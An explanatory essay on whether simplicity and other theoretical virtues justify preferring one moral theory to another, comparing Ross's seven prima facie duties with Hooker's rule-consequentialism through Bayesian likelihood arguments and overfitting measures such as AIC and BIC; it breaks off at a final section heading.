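# Simplicity and other theoretical virtues as reasons to choose one moral theory over another

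## Two theories that fit the same verdicts, and the virtues meant to choose between them

A moral theory is a set of principles that yields judgments about which acts are right, wrong or permissible, together with an account of why those judgments hold. Philosophers usually test a theory against *case verdicts*, their judgments about particular acts, real or imagined. A theory's *fit* is how well it reproduces the verdicts people accept. Many philosophers also want a theory to have few principles, derive many duties from a single source, or explain its verdicts. These features are called *theoretical virtues*, a term from the philosophy of science, and philosophers disagree about how much they matter. The disagreement is easiest to examine when two theories give the same verdicts but differ in their virtues, because fit then gives no reason to prefer either one.

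A much-discussed pair of this kind is the theory W. D. Ross published in 1930 and the one Brad Hooker defended in his 2000 book *Ideal Code, Real World*.

### Ross's seven duties and Hooker's one principle

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, denied that any single characteristic makes all right acts right. He divided duties under six headings, the first of which has two parts, so that the list comes to seven:

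- *Fidelity*: duties that rest on a promise, including an implicit one, such as the undertaking not to lie that a person gives by entering into conversation.
- *Reparation*: duties that rest on one's own earlier wrongful act.
- *Gratitude*: duties that rest on services other people have done one.
- *Justice*: duties to upset or prevent a distribution of happiness that does not match the merit of the people concerned.
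- *Beneficence*: duties that rest on the existence of others whose virtue, intelligence or pleasure one can increase.
- *Self-improvement*: duties that rest on the possibility of increasing one's own virtue or intelligence.
- *Non-maleficence*: duties not to injure others, which Ross thought more stringent than beneficence.

Ross called these "prima facie" duties and apologised for the phrase, since it suggests an appearance that may be an illusion. He meant something real in the situation that always counts for or against an act, though a weightier duty can outweigh it. Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, follows the philosopher Shelly Kagan in preferring the name *pro tanto* duty. Ross held that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if that is the only way to prevent a serious accident, but that the promise still counts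 for something. He gave no formula for weighing one duty against another. He thought the general duties were self-evident, but called a judgment about what to do when they conflict a "considered opinion (it is never more)".

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final. McNaughton (1996) points out in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that Ross later shortened it. Ross argued that justice is a case of beneficence, because a distribution according to merit is one kind of good, and he was inclined to merge self-improvement into beneficence as well. Merging both leaves five duties. Later writers usually compare Hooker's theory with the longer list.

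Hooker's theory is a form of rule-consequentialism, which selects rules for their good consequences and uses those rules to determine which acts are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names George Berkeley, writing in 1712, as arguably the first to hold such a view. Hooker, in a formulation that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Ideal Code, Real World* reproduces, looks for the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in all parts of the world, in each new generation, internalised its rules. The acts that this code forbids are wrong, and no others are. To internalise a rule is roughly to be disposed to follow it, to feel guilt at breaking it and to resent others who do. A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Value is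 measured in well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes every cost of getting people to internalise the code. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

The best code contains the seven duties, or something very close to them. People who could not rely on one another's promises would lose most of the benefits of cooperation, so the best code requires promise-keeping. A code that allowed people to injure others would lower well-being, so the best code forbids injury. A code with the single rule "Maximize the good" would do badly, because everyone would know that others would kill or steal whenever doing so maximized the good, and trust would collapse. Hooker adds a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, so that nobody has to tell a murderer the truth about where the victim is hiding.

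In Ross's best-known test case, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom no promise was made. All other effects are equal. A theory whose only principle is to produce the most good requires breaking the promise. Ross thought this plainly mistaken, because only a much larger difference could justify the breach. Hooker's theory also requires keeping the promise, since the best code contains a rule about promises and losing one unit is not a disaster that would justify breaking it. But Ross holds that the promise itself grounds the duty, with no deeper principle behind it, while Hooker derives the duty from what would follow if nearly everyone internalised a code that contained it.

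### How close the match is

Hooker argued that his theory is preferable to Ross's because it derives its duties from a single principle. Most of his critics have not disputed that the two theories' verdicts match, but have asked whether anything follows from that. Among the pluralists whom Brand-Ballard answers, Philip Stratton-Lake questioned whether Hooker's principle can justify Ross's duties, and Alan Thomas argued that it would be a surprising coincidence if all our ethical beliefs stemmed from one principle. Others attributed the search for such a principle to an excessive taste for simplicity or a wish to imitate natural science.

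Suikkanen disputes the match in *A Dilemma for Rule-Consequentialism*, asking which code applies when circumstances change. If the best code for present circumstances applies everywhere, it forbids breaking promises even in a world where a demon makes anyone to whom a promise is kept slightly worse off, because the harm is too small to be a disaster. Suikkanen thinks breaking promises in that world would no longer be wrong. If each set of circumstances has its own best code, sadism would be permitted in a world where an angel compensates its victims so well that they end up slightly better off. Suikkanen thinks it would still be wrong. Ross's theory handles the demon case easily, because non-maleficence can outweigh a weakened duty of fidelity. The argument does show that the two theories can give different verdicts, but it relies on a demon and an angel to do so and leaves their agreement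 over ordinary cases mostly intact.

A more everyday doubt concerns the duty to help. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines Molly, who could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her whole fortune to Oxfam. Hooker's rule requires people to help those in greater need even at significant personal cost, but it adds up that cost over a whole life instead of assessing each request afresh. Molly may apparently keep her money, and the reviewer wonders whether considered moral judgment would agree. It is hard to tell whether Ross's theory would differ, because he gave his duties no fixed weights and his theory can therefore accommodate either verdict.

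Levy (2008) argues more generally, in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism*, that people hold so many moral judgments, and each theory has so many implications, that nobody can count the agreements and compare totals. Philosophers who say that their theory fits best often rely on a handful of examples. Two theories can therefore be said to give the same verdicts only over the cases that someone has compared. Hooker also largely accepts James Griffin's objection that we cannot know with any certainty which code would maximise well-being, and he answers that we should keep to conventional morality where no alternative is clearly better. This fallback, like the rule for ties, draws his theory towards verdicts that people already accept, so part of the match comes from the way he built the theory.

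### The vocabulary of the dispute

Hooker's theory is a form of *monism*, the view that morality rests on one basic principle. The most familiar form is classical utilitarianism, on which the one basic duty is to bring about as much happiness as possible. Ross's theory is a form of *pluralism*, the view that there are several basic principles. Pluralists also want no more basic principles than they need. McNaughton defends Ross on this ground, pointing out that Ross reduces the duty to obey the law, for instance, to gratitude, fidelity and beneficence acting together.

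*Particularism* is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles. In the card game Cheat, players have to lie, and the fact that a statement is a lie does not seem to count against making it. McNaughton uses this example to show how Ross can treat lying as wrong only when it breaks an implicit promise or does harm. A particularist would go further and say that any consideration, including a promise, may matter in one case and not in another.

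*Reflective equilibrium* is the state in which a person's principles and verdicts about cases cohere, and also the method of reaching it by adjusting each to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), by Julia Driver, illustrates the need for it with two cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Edward, the driver of a runaway trolley, can turn it away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. David, a surgeon, can kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Most people think that Edward may turn the trolley and that David may not operate. Anyone who began with the principle that it is right to kill one to save five must qualify the principle or give up the verdict about David. Levy calls the method *narrow* when it adjusts only moral judgments and principles to one another, and *wide* when it also draws on other beliefs, such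 as those about human nature or rationality. Hooker describes his own method as narrow, but Levy thinks it is wider.

*Underdetermination* occurs when the available evidence fits more than one theory. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the example of the particle and wave theories of light. Both accounted for refraction, and almost a hundred years passed before an experiment decided between them. Baumann's *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* applies the idea to moral theories that give the same verdicts but explain them in incompatible ways. In ethics, a new case can likewise decide between theories, and Suikkanen uses his demon and his angel for this purpose.

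### The virtues on the lists

The best-known list of theoretical virtues in the philosophy of science comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who named five characteristics of a good theory in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). A theory is accurate if its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters. It has scope if its consequences reach well beyond the observations it was first meant to explain. It is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated, and fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relations among known ones.

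Ethicists have drawn up lists of their own. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, compares those of Kagan, Hooker, Mark Timmons and Driver.

| Writer | Year | Virtues named |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, on scientific theories | 1977 | accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness |
| Kagan | 1991 | simplicity, power, overall coherence |
| Hooker | 2012 | generality, foundational unity, codifiability and commensurability, among others |
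| Timmons | 2013 | consistency, explanatory power |
| Driver | 2022 | systematicity, depth, simplicity, coherence, accuracy |

Accuracy, which both Kuhn and Driver include, is another name for fit. Codifiability means that morality can be written down as principles, and commensurability means that different moral considerations can be weighed against each other. Driver's entry adds applicability, since a theory that makes right action unknowable is useless as a guide. None of the four ethicists' lists, as Zhao reports them, includes fruitfulness. The nearest thing to it is the requirement in Hooker's book that a theory help with moral questions on which people are unsure or disagree. Levy sets out the book's other requirements: a theory should cohere with convictions that survive careful reflection, be consistent, start from attractive general beliefs about morality, and identify a fundamental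 principle that explains and impartially justifies our more specific convictions.

Zhao works with consistency, simplicity and depth. He defines a set of principles as simple if it is small and uses few basic moral concepts, and as deep if it lies far enough from particular cases to help us understand them. His notion of simplicity differs slightly from Kuhn's, which has more to do with order among the phenomena and is close to what ethicists call unity. By Zhao's definitions, Hooker's theory is both simpler and deeper than Ross's, at least at first sight.

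Kuhn warned that a shared list of criteria does not settle the choice between theories. Scientists can reasonably differ about how a criterion applies to a given theory, and the criteria conflict. Consistency with the physics accepted at the time favoured Ptolemy's earth-centred system, while simplicity, in one sense, favoured Copernicus's.

### What a virtue might be good for

People who agree that simplicity is a virtue may mean different things by it. Some take it as *evidence of truth*, so that the simpler theory is more likely to be correct, other things being equal. Others treat it as a *tie-breaker* that counts only when two theories fit equally well. It may also be only a *practical convenience*, which makes a theory easier to state, teach and use but no more likely to be true.

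These roles can overlap. Someone who regards simplicity as evidence will naturally let it break ties, and Tulodziecki describes this as a prominent reply to underdetermination in science. Its opponents accept that scientists choose the simpler theory but think they do so for pragmatic reasons. Calling simplicity a tie-breaker therefore leaves open whether it gives a reason to *believe* the winner or only to *use* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* draws the same distinction between an epistemic principle, that it is rational to believe the simpler theory, and a methodological one, that it is rational to adopt it as a working theory. For example, a hospital ethics committee could consult Hooker's principle on a new question while remaining undecided about whether his theory or Ross's was true.

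Preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well is different from giving up some fit to gain simplicity. Hooker asks only for the former, and Brand-Ballard notes that Hooker does not try to persuade people to abandon their considered convictions. Utilitarians often do, as in the case of the 1,001 units, where they must tell most people that their verdict about the promise is wrong. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a moral philosopher should seek unity of principle even where this meant revising common-sense morality. Zhao calls such an approach "radical moral theorizing" and contrasts it with more conservative kinds of inquiry, which give fit much greater weight.

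Opponents of simplicity in ethics often quote Ross's remark that it is "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple". Ross was writing about two theories that he thought did not fit the facts: Kant's, which allows no exceptions to certain duties, and that of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, which recognises only the duty to produce good. His remark rules out trading fit for simplicity in those cases, but it does not settle what to think of a simple theory that gives the right verdicts, which Hooker claims to offer.

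Moral theories may rarely fit our verdicts about cases equally well. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that competing hypotheses seldom explain a phenomenon equally well, so a principle reserved for ties will rarely apply. If the same is true of moral theories, then in most choices between them, one theory fits the verdicts less well than the other. How much worse a fit is acceptable for the sake of simplicity or another virtue depends partly on how far people can trust those verdicts.

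## The case that simpler moral theories are more likely to be true

In a 1996 article in *Mind*, Hooker assessed his rule-consequentialism and Ross's theory by the same four-part method. According to his abstract, Ross-style pluralism looks extremely attractive by this method. But if the implications of rule-consequentialism match our considered convictions equally well, rule-consequentialism looks better still because it is more unified.

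Even someone who grants the equal match can ask why unity should count. Hooker might mean that a unified theory is more likely to be true, but as Zhao points out, his book takes no side on whether there are moral truths. Zhao adds that moral philosophers seldom explain why they value simplicity and depth, and that some think their value is obvious. His own explanation is open only to people who accept *moral realism*, the view that there are moral truths for a theory to get right.

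### From common causes to common principles

Suppose two students hand in essays that are identical word for word. Either they worked together, or each happened to write the same essay alone. Zhao takes the example from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, who was developing an argument by Hans Reichenbach. Identical essays are quite likely if the students worked together and almost impossible if they did not. Statisticians call the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence the hypothesis's *likelihood*. This is different from the probability of the hypothesis itself, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

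P(together | essays) / P(alone | essays) = [P(together) / P(alone)] × [P(essays | together) / P(essays | alone)]

The first bracket on the right contains the *prior* probabilities, which a person assigns before seeing the evidence, and the second contains the likelihoods. The essays should persuade anyone who didn't start out thinking that solitary work was vastly more probable than collaboration. Collaboration is also the simpler hypothesis, because it needs only one process and solitary work needs two. Similarly, a single force of gravity explains both why objects fall to the ground and why planets attract one another.

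In Zhao's version for ethics, the facts to explain are that injuring people is wrong, that breaking promises is wrong, that failing to return kindness is wrong, and so on. Pluralists explain each fact separately, while monists trace them all to one feature, such as a tendency to cause suffering, which always counts in the same way. Suppose someone knows that pluralism is true but has no idea which duties exist. For all they know, injury might be wrong and promise-breaking permissible, or the other way round, so n kinds of act allow 2ⁿ patterns. Someone who knows only that monism is true faces fewer possibilities, because choosing the one feature settles the status of every kind of act at once. With m candidate features, there are only m patterns. The actual pattern therefore has a probability of 1/2ⁿ on pluralism and 1/m on monism.

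Zhao leaves n and m open, so any figures are only an illustration. Let n be 7, one for each of Ross's duties, and let m be 20. Pluralism then gives the actual pattern a probability of 1/128 and monism gives it 1/20, a ratio of 6.4 in favour of monism. Someone who began undecided should end up about 86% confident in monism. Only someone who began more than 86% confident in pluralism should remain a pluralist. Zhao thinks the argument succeeds unless pluralism is "drastically more plausible beforehand", but prior odds of 6.4 to 1 in its favour are hardly drastic. On Ross's shorter list of five duties there are 32 patterns, and the ratio falls to 1.6.

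Even a larger ratio would not single out Hooker's theory. Sober (2026) warns in *Ockham's Razor* that evidence that a common cause exists is separate from evidence about what that cause is. Suppose that three of the twenty features yield Ross's duties: Hooker's, a Kantian one, and T. M. Scanlon's, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Monism would then be 19.2 times as likely as pluralism to produce the actual pattern, but Hooker's theory would get only a third of that support.

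### Whether a pluralist must spread belief evenly

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Ockham's Razors* describes Sober's standard way of testing arguments of this kind. He fixes a measure of simplicity, finds conditions under which the simpler hypothesis gives the evidence a higher probability, and asks whether those conditions are plausible. Zhao's argument requires pluralists to spread their belief evenly over all the patterns, and monists to draw up a fairly short list of candidate features without first looking at the duties.

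Spreading probability evenly over the patterns has strange results. Add ten harmless kinds of act to the seven duties, such as whistling and wearing a hat, and there are 131,072 patterns. If the monist's feature correctly leaves all ten permissible, the ratio in favour of monism rises from 6.4 to more than 6,500. But no pluralist ever doubted that wearing a hat is permissible, so its permissibility is not strong evidence against Ross.

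Pluralists can be just as confident about the duties themselves. Suppose, again for illustration, that on pluralism each of Ross's seven duties is 95% likely, independently of the others. The probability that all seven hold is then 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. That is fourteen times the monist's 1/20, so the same evidence now favours pluralism. A probability of about 65% for each duty would be enough to match the monist's 1/20. The degree to which simplicity favours truth therefore depends on how probable each possibility is, as well as on how many possibilities each hypothesis allows, which Zhao treats as the only factor.

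A monist will ask where the 95% comes from. If it comes from the conviction that breaking promises is wrong, the pluralist has counted the same evidence twice, once in setting the probability and once in confirming it. Ross could answer that the duties are self-evident, like mathematical axioms, and so need no other support.

Someone who does not share Ross's confidence can reply that there are 128 equally confident versions of pluralism, one for each pattern. Averaged over all of them, the probability of the actual pattern is 1/128 again. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, makes the general point by distinguishing models from specific theories. A model leaves some details open. For example, "y depends on x in a straight line" leaves open the slope. Filling in the details to fit the data raises the likelihood almost to 1 but lowers the prior probability, because the completed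 theory is only one of many that the model allowed. A pluralist can therefore use the 0.70 only if they have a reason, apart from the evidence in question, to prefer Ross's list to the 127 others.

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, observes that the essays allow the same manoeuvre. The hypothesis that the students worked alone *and happened to write the same words* has a likelihood of 1, but nobody believes it because its prior probability is tiny. Lange notes the awkward consequence that, if we measure support by how many times the evidence multiplies a hypothesis's probability, the identical essays support this hypothesis exactly as much as they support collaboration. Collaboration remains far more believable only because it was more believable to begin with.

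Monists, like pluralists, need not treat all twenty features alike. A monist who was already 95% sure of the right one would give the actual pattern a probability of 0.95, against the pluralist's 0.70. But it is harder to be so sure of a single principle in advance. A simple principle about suffering may look plausible, but if it requires people to break promises whenever that slightly reduces suffering, it does not produce Ross's duties as he understood them. Hooker's principle comes much closer, but it includes clauses about an overwhelming majority, each new generation, priority for the worst off and the costs of getting people to internalise the rules. Few people would be confident of all that before seeing which duties followed from it. Hooker can claim in advance only that the general idea behind the principle, an impartial concern for how well people's lives go, is attractive.

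Those clauses also lengthen the monist's list. Huemer attributes the advantage of simple models to their having fewer *adjustable parameters*, values a theorist can choose to suit the data. How much priority the worst off receive and how large the overwhelming majority must be are parameters in this sense. If each of the twenty features came in eight versions, each producing its own pattern, there would be 160 candidates and pluralism would have the higher likelihood. In practice many versions would produce the same pattern, so monism's likelihood would fall by less, but monism is no longer obviously the more restrictive view.

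The monist's advantage disappears if any shared feature can count as the one that makes acts wrong. Any set of duties shares some feature, if only that of appearing on a particular list, so monism would be compatible with all 128 patterns and predict nothing. Huemer finds this fault in physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical ones. Its defenders praise its simplicity, but they can match physical states to mental states in whatever way fits the correlations scientists discover, so physicalism rules out no more than its rival does. Monists can avoid the problem by admitting only natural or unified features, but this assumes that a wrong-making feature must be simple, which is close to what they wanted to show.

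Even if these difficulties had answers, Lange's work suggests that it would be only a small coincidence if Ross's duties had no common source. He thinks that the simplicity of a common explanation counts for more when the thing explained is very specific, and for less when the cases it must unify are many and diverse. Two essays may share thousands of words, but the seven kinds of act in Zhao's set-up share only their wrongness, and they are as different from one another as ingratitude and assault.

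### Whether moral truth should be expected to be simple

Sober has long denied that simplicity counts as evidence for the same reason in every subject. Sober (1990), in *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, argues that when parsimony makes a hypothesis more plausible, it does so because of background assumptions about the particular subject. One of his examples comes from evolutionary biology. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a ring with the adult males on the outside. Some biologists thought this trait had evolved because it was good for the group. George Williams replied that, given the size of wolves, large animals do best to face them and small ones do best to flee, so a ring forms even if each ox acts only in its own interest. He preferred his explanation as the more parsimonious. Sober points out that both explanations, if true, would account for the ring equally well, so the preference must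 rest on something else, namely a biological reason for thinking that traits rarely evolve for the good of the group. Similarly, if Hooker's and Ross's theories really do give the same verdicts, a preference for Hooker's must rest on something other than the verdicts.

Sober's *Parsimony*, an article from about 2000, analyses a case in which the simpler hypothesis is better supported because it makes the evidence more probable. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that all life now on Earth is related, because nearly all of it uses one genetic code. A single ancestor is a simpler hypothesis than, say, 27 separate origins. But Sober shows that the argument works only because the code is arbitrary, since many others would have worked, and because changing an established code is usually harmful. Without those facts, a shared code would not be surprising even if life had begun 27 times.

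It is hard to find an ethical counterpart to these facts. No process distributed wrongness among kinds of act, and if Ross was right that the duties are like axioms, they could not have been otherwise. Zhao's probabilities must therefore be degrees of belief rather than frequencies. Sober is wary of such probabilities even for scientific theories, because two people who start with different degrees of belief need something objective to settle their disagreement. Lange, answering a related worry of Sober's about the philosophy of mind, says that the argument from a common source does not need an exact probability for the evidence on the rival view, only one below 1. If monism makes the evidence certain, this is enough for the evidence to favor monism, as Zhao argues. But monism does not make the evidence certain if the monist has to choose among twenty features, and then whether the evidence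 favors monism depends on the figures.

Sober also notes that "there is at least one basic principle" is more probable than "there are at least two", because it asserts less. But Hooker and Ross disagree about whether there is *exactly* one, and Sober sees no a priori reason to think exactly one more probable than exactly two. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further and rejects the general claim that the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable, other things being equal.

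Huemer reaches a similarly negative conclusion about philosophy. He examines four explanations of why simplicity is a virtue in science and argues that none of them supports physicalism or nominalism, the denial that there are universals such as redness. He is concerned with the number of things or kinds of thing a theory posits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from *elegance*, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles. Hooker is concerned with elegance, so Huemer's conclusion does not automatically extend to ethics, where the four explanations give simpler theories slightly more support.

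- *The record of science.* Scientists have succeeded while preferring simple theories, so the preference probably helps. Moral philosophy has no comparable record of agreement or successful prediction.
- *No upper limit on complexity.* A theory can have any number of principles from one upwards, and the probabilities of all these possibilities must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. One series that meets this condition gives a probability of 1/2 to one principle, 1/4 to two and 1/128 to seven. Huemer thinks this reasoning cannot help physicalists, because there are only a few possible views about how mind and body are related. The number of basic duties does form an endless series. But the probabilities need to shrink only in the long run, so they could first rise to a peak at five or seven.
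- *The number of complex theories.* If simple and complex theories as groups are equally likely to include the truth, and the complex group is larger, then each complex theory has a smaller share. With a stock of 20 features there are 20 one-principle theories and 77,520 theories with seven principles. By this reckoning, a particular one-principle theory starts out 3,876 times as probable as a particular seven-principle one, even though monism as a whole has no advantage. The result depends entirely on the decision to group theories by their number of principles, and Huemer distrusts such decisions in the physicalism case.
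- *Likelihood.* If a simple theory allows two outcomes and a complex one allows four, and each treats its own outcomes as equally probable, an outcome that both allow has a probability of 1/2 on the simple theory and 1/4 on the complex one. Huemer favours this explanation, and Zhao's argument is an application of it.

Huemer illustrates the limits of the fourth explanation with a lamp and a computer that go off at the same moment. A power failure explains this better than a blown bulb and a separate computer crash. But if the owner returns after six months away to find both off, two separate breakdowns explain it better, because a power failure would have to be in progress just as the owner returned. The power failure is still the simpler hypothesis, but its simplicity no longer seems to matter.

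Brenner (2023), in *Theoretical virtues and the methodological analogy between science and metaphysics*, disagrees with Huemer about how simplicity supports a theory. For any finite body of evidence, some wildly complex theory entails exactly that evidence and nothing else. We should reject that theory even though it has a perfect likelihood. An ethical example would be a "theory" that merely listed every accepted verdict. Brenner concludes that simplicity must raise a theory's prior probability. Huemer could reply that the list already has a tiny prior probability, since it is one of an enormous number of possible lists. They would then disagree about whether a theory loses probability because it is complex or because it has so many rivals of the same kind. If Brenner is right, Hooker's theory has a higher prior probability than Ross's, and this doesn't depend on a coincidence among the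 duties. A sufficiently high prior probability could even make up for a poorer fit with the verdicts.

Brenner doubts that any argument successfully shows that simple theories are more likely to be true, but suggests that we may be entitled to believe it without one, partly because giving it up may invite widespread scepticism. He is defending metaphysicians who rely on simplicity because scientists do. Bueno and Shalkowski (2019), in *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, oppose these metaphysicians with examples from the history of science, including Kuhn's case of Ptolemy and Copernicus. They count Ptolemy's agreement with the accepted physics as greater unity, so by their count anyone who had chosen the more virtuous theory would have chosen the false one. But one failure does not refute a claim about what is *more likely*, and Sober counts the same episode in favour of simplicity, since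 Copernicus explained the motions of the different planets partly by the one motion of the Earth. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, accepts that scientists have good evidence for preferring simple models when their data contain random errors, but argues that philosophers need a different kind of parsimony, for which science provides only weak support.

Zhao's explanation of why realists disagree about moral simplicity fits Sober's view that reasons to prefer simplicity must come from the subject matter. *Naturalists* hold that ethics describes part of the natural world. Zhao says they tend to expect a simple moral theory because they think nature usually has simple explanations. *Non-naturalists* hold that moral facts are separate from the natural world, so the simplicity of nature gives them no reason to expect morality to be simple. Zhao finds that naturalists are accordingly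 friendlier to unified theories, and that many non-naturalists are particularists.

The division is less tidy than this suggests, since Moore, for example, was both a leading non-naturalist and a monist. Non-naturalists could also look to mathematics, which is full of unexpected connections. Lange gives the example of Leibniz, who noticed by 1695 that the formula for a power of a sum resembles the formula for the repeated derivative of a product. Mathematicians later traced both to a single theorem. Lange thinks each such discovery is some evidence that other striking similarities also have a common explanation. But his examples come from physics and mathematics, and he applies the lesson to questions about knowledge, not to moral duties.

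Naturalists need to say which part of nature morality resembles. If moral facts are facts about human needs and cooperation, the nearest sciences are anthropology and sociology, not physics. Lange quotes Wesley Salmon's remark that in those fields an extremely simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. A naturalist could reasonably expect the grounds of duty to be as mixed as the causes of most social behaviour.

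In Zhao's account, a realist's choice of theory depends on how much they trust their ordinary moral judgments, as well as on whether they expect morality to be simple. Ross trusted his a great deal, so he had little reason to give up any of them for the sake of unity. A realist who thinks many ordinary moral judgments are mistaken has less to lose by contradicting them, and may prefer a simple theory even without believing that morality is simple.

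## The case that simplicity guards against fitting mistaken intuitions

Even someone who expects morality to be complicated can have a reason to prefer simple theories, because some of our judgments about particular cases are probably wrong. A theory flexible enough to match every judgment will also match the mistaken ones, and so will tend to give wrong answers about new cases. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued in a book that philosophers do it too.

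### Curves through faulty measurements

Scientists who measure a quantity y at several values of x usually want an equation that gives y for other values of x. They can always find one that passes exactly through every point, as Williamson (2023) explains in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). For n points, they can use a polynomial of degree n − 1, an equation whose highest power of x is n − 1. It has n coefficients that they can adjust to fit the data, and so n *degrees of freedom*.

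Some of the measurements will be wrong, and the curve passes through those too. Suppose that y always equals x, and that measurements at 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the last is one too high. The cubic through all four points is y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6. At x = 6, where the true value is 6, it gives 26. The straight line that comes closest to the four points misses all of them slightly but gives 7.6 at x = 6.

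When new measurements come in, the old curve almost certainly misses them. The scientist can add terms until a new curve fits everything, but away from the measured points the new curve will usually behave differently from the old one, and it will miss the next measurements too. Overfitting also hides measurement errors, because no point looks suspicious if the curve goes through them all. With a simpler curve, a badly wrong measurement is more likely to stand out, so the scientist can check it.

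Williamson compares a philosopher's verdicts about imagined cases to measurements. He does not think that most of them are wrong. But someone who is 95% sure of each of 40 verdicts should be about 87% sure that at least one is mistaken, if the errors are independent. Philosophers who abandon a theory after a single counterexample therefore risk permanently discarding a true theory because of one mistaken verdict. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call such a method *error-fragile*. Williamson argues that taking more care over each verdict will not solve the problem, because many verdicts come from *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that usually give the right answer, and everyone who uses the same shortcut makes the same mistakes.

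In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson suggests that one of these heuristics is to combine reasons as if placing weights on a scale, so that each reason adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, and that this sometimes leads people astray. If he is right, a person could have Ross's list of duties exactly right and still misjudge what to do when those duties conflict.

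Williamson's main example of overfitting in philosophy is the attempt to define knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck, and most philosophers judge that these people lack knowledge. Philosophers added conditions to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, critics found new counterexamples, and the definitions grew longer without converging. Williamson does not conclude that the original definition was correct. He says that anyone who wants to blame the verdicts about Gettier's cases on a heuristic must, among other things, specify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces those verdicts. A utilitarian who dismisses the usual verdict about Ross's 1,001 units would need to give a similar explanation, however simple the principle of utility is.

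### How much fit an extra parameter is worth

Philosophers of science used to think that data could not settle how many terms a curve should have, and that scientists had to rely on prior probabilities, a background theory or simplicity itself. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued otherwise in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), using a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. On average, a curve fits the data used to draw it better than it will fit new data, because the scientist has adjusted it partly to errors in those data. Akaike worked out the average size of this advantage, which grows with the number of adjustable parameters. Correcting for it gives an estimate of how well the curve will predict, the *Akaike information criterion* or AIC. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, recalls that this was a revelation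 to philosophers of science, who had thought that judging simplicity took rare insight rather than a formula.

On this account, simplicity helps prediction whether or not the truth is simple. If the data are few and noisy, a straight line can predict better than a curve of the correct general shape, because the curve has extra coefficients that can't be estimated accurately from such data.

An invented example shows how the reasoning might work in ethics. Suppose that philosophers accept verdicts about 40 cases. Theory A has one adjustable parameter and misses 6 of the verdicts, while Theory B has seven and misses only 2. Each theory also needs an error rate, e, the probability that an accepted verdict is wrong if the theory is right, so A has 2 parameters in all and B has 8. If a theory misses m of n verdicts, the likelihood is

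L = eᵐ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

This is highest when e = m/n, which is 15% for A and 5% for B. AIC and a common alternative, the *Bayesian information criterion* or BIC, both start from this highest likelihood and add a penalty for the number of parameters, k:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

| Theory | Parameters | Verdicts missed | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 of 40 | 33.8 | 37.8 | 41.2 |
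| B | 8 | 2 of 40 | 15.9 | 31.9 | 45.4 |

Lower scores are better, so AIC favours the complex theory, B, and BIC favours the simple theory, A. They disagree because, with 40 verdicts, each parameter adds 2 to a theory's AIC but about 3.7 to its BIC. AIC estimates predictive accuracy, while BIC approximates the probability of the data averaged over the values that a theory's parameters might take. BIC is closer to the likelihood in Zhao's argument for monism, which also averaged over the possibilities that a theory leaves open.

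The advantage of simplicity shrinks as the number of verdicts grows. With 80 verdicts, if each theory misses the same proportion as before, the difference in fit doubles but BIC's penalty per parameter rises only from 3.7 to 4.4. BIC then favours B too, by 66.8 to 76.4. A philosopher who prefers simple theories on these grounds should therefore accept a complicated one if enough independent verdicts support it.

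If both theories miss 6 of the 40 verdicts, they fit equally well, and only the complexity penalty separates their scores, by 12 on AIC and 22.1 on BIC. The choice between Hooker's theory and Ross's looks similar. But a better score for predictive accuracy matters only if the theories make different predictions. If Hooker's theory and Ross's agree about every possible case, neither can predict better, and the argument from overfitting gives no reason to choose between them. If they agree only about the cases compared so far, the argument gives a reason to trust the simpler theory in cases where they disagree.

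Ross's theory may guard against mistaken intuitions less well than B does. Once someone has set B's seven parameters, B gives a verdict on every new case. Ross fixed no weights for his duties, so hardly any judgment about a conflict of duties could contradict his theory and give him a reason to re-examine it.

### Why the formulas fit ethics badly

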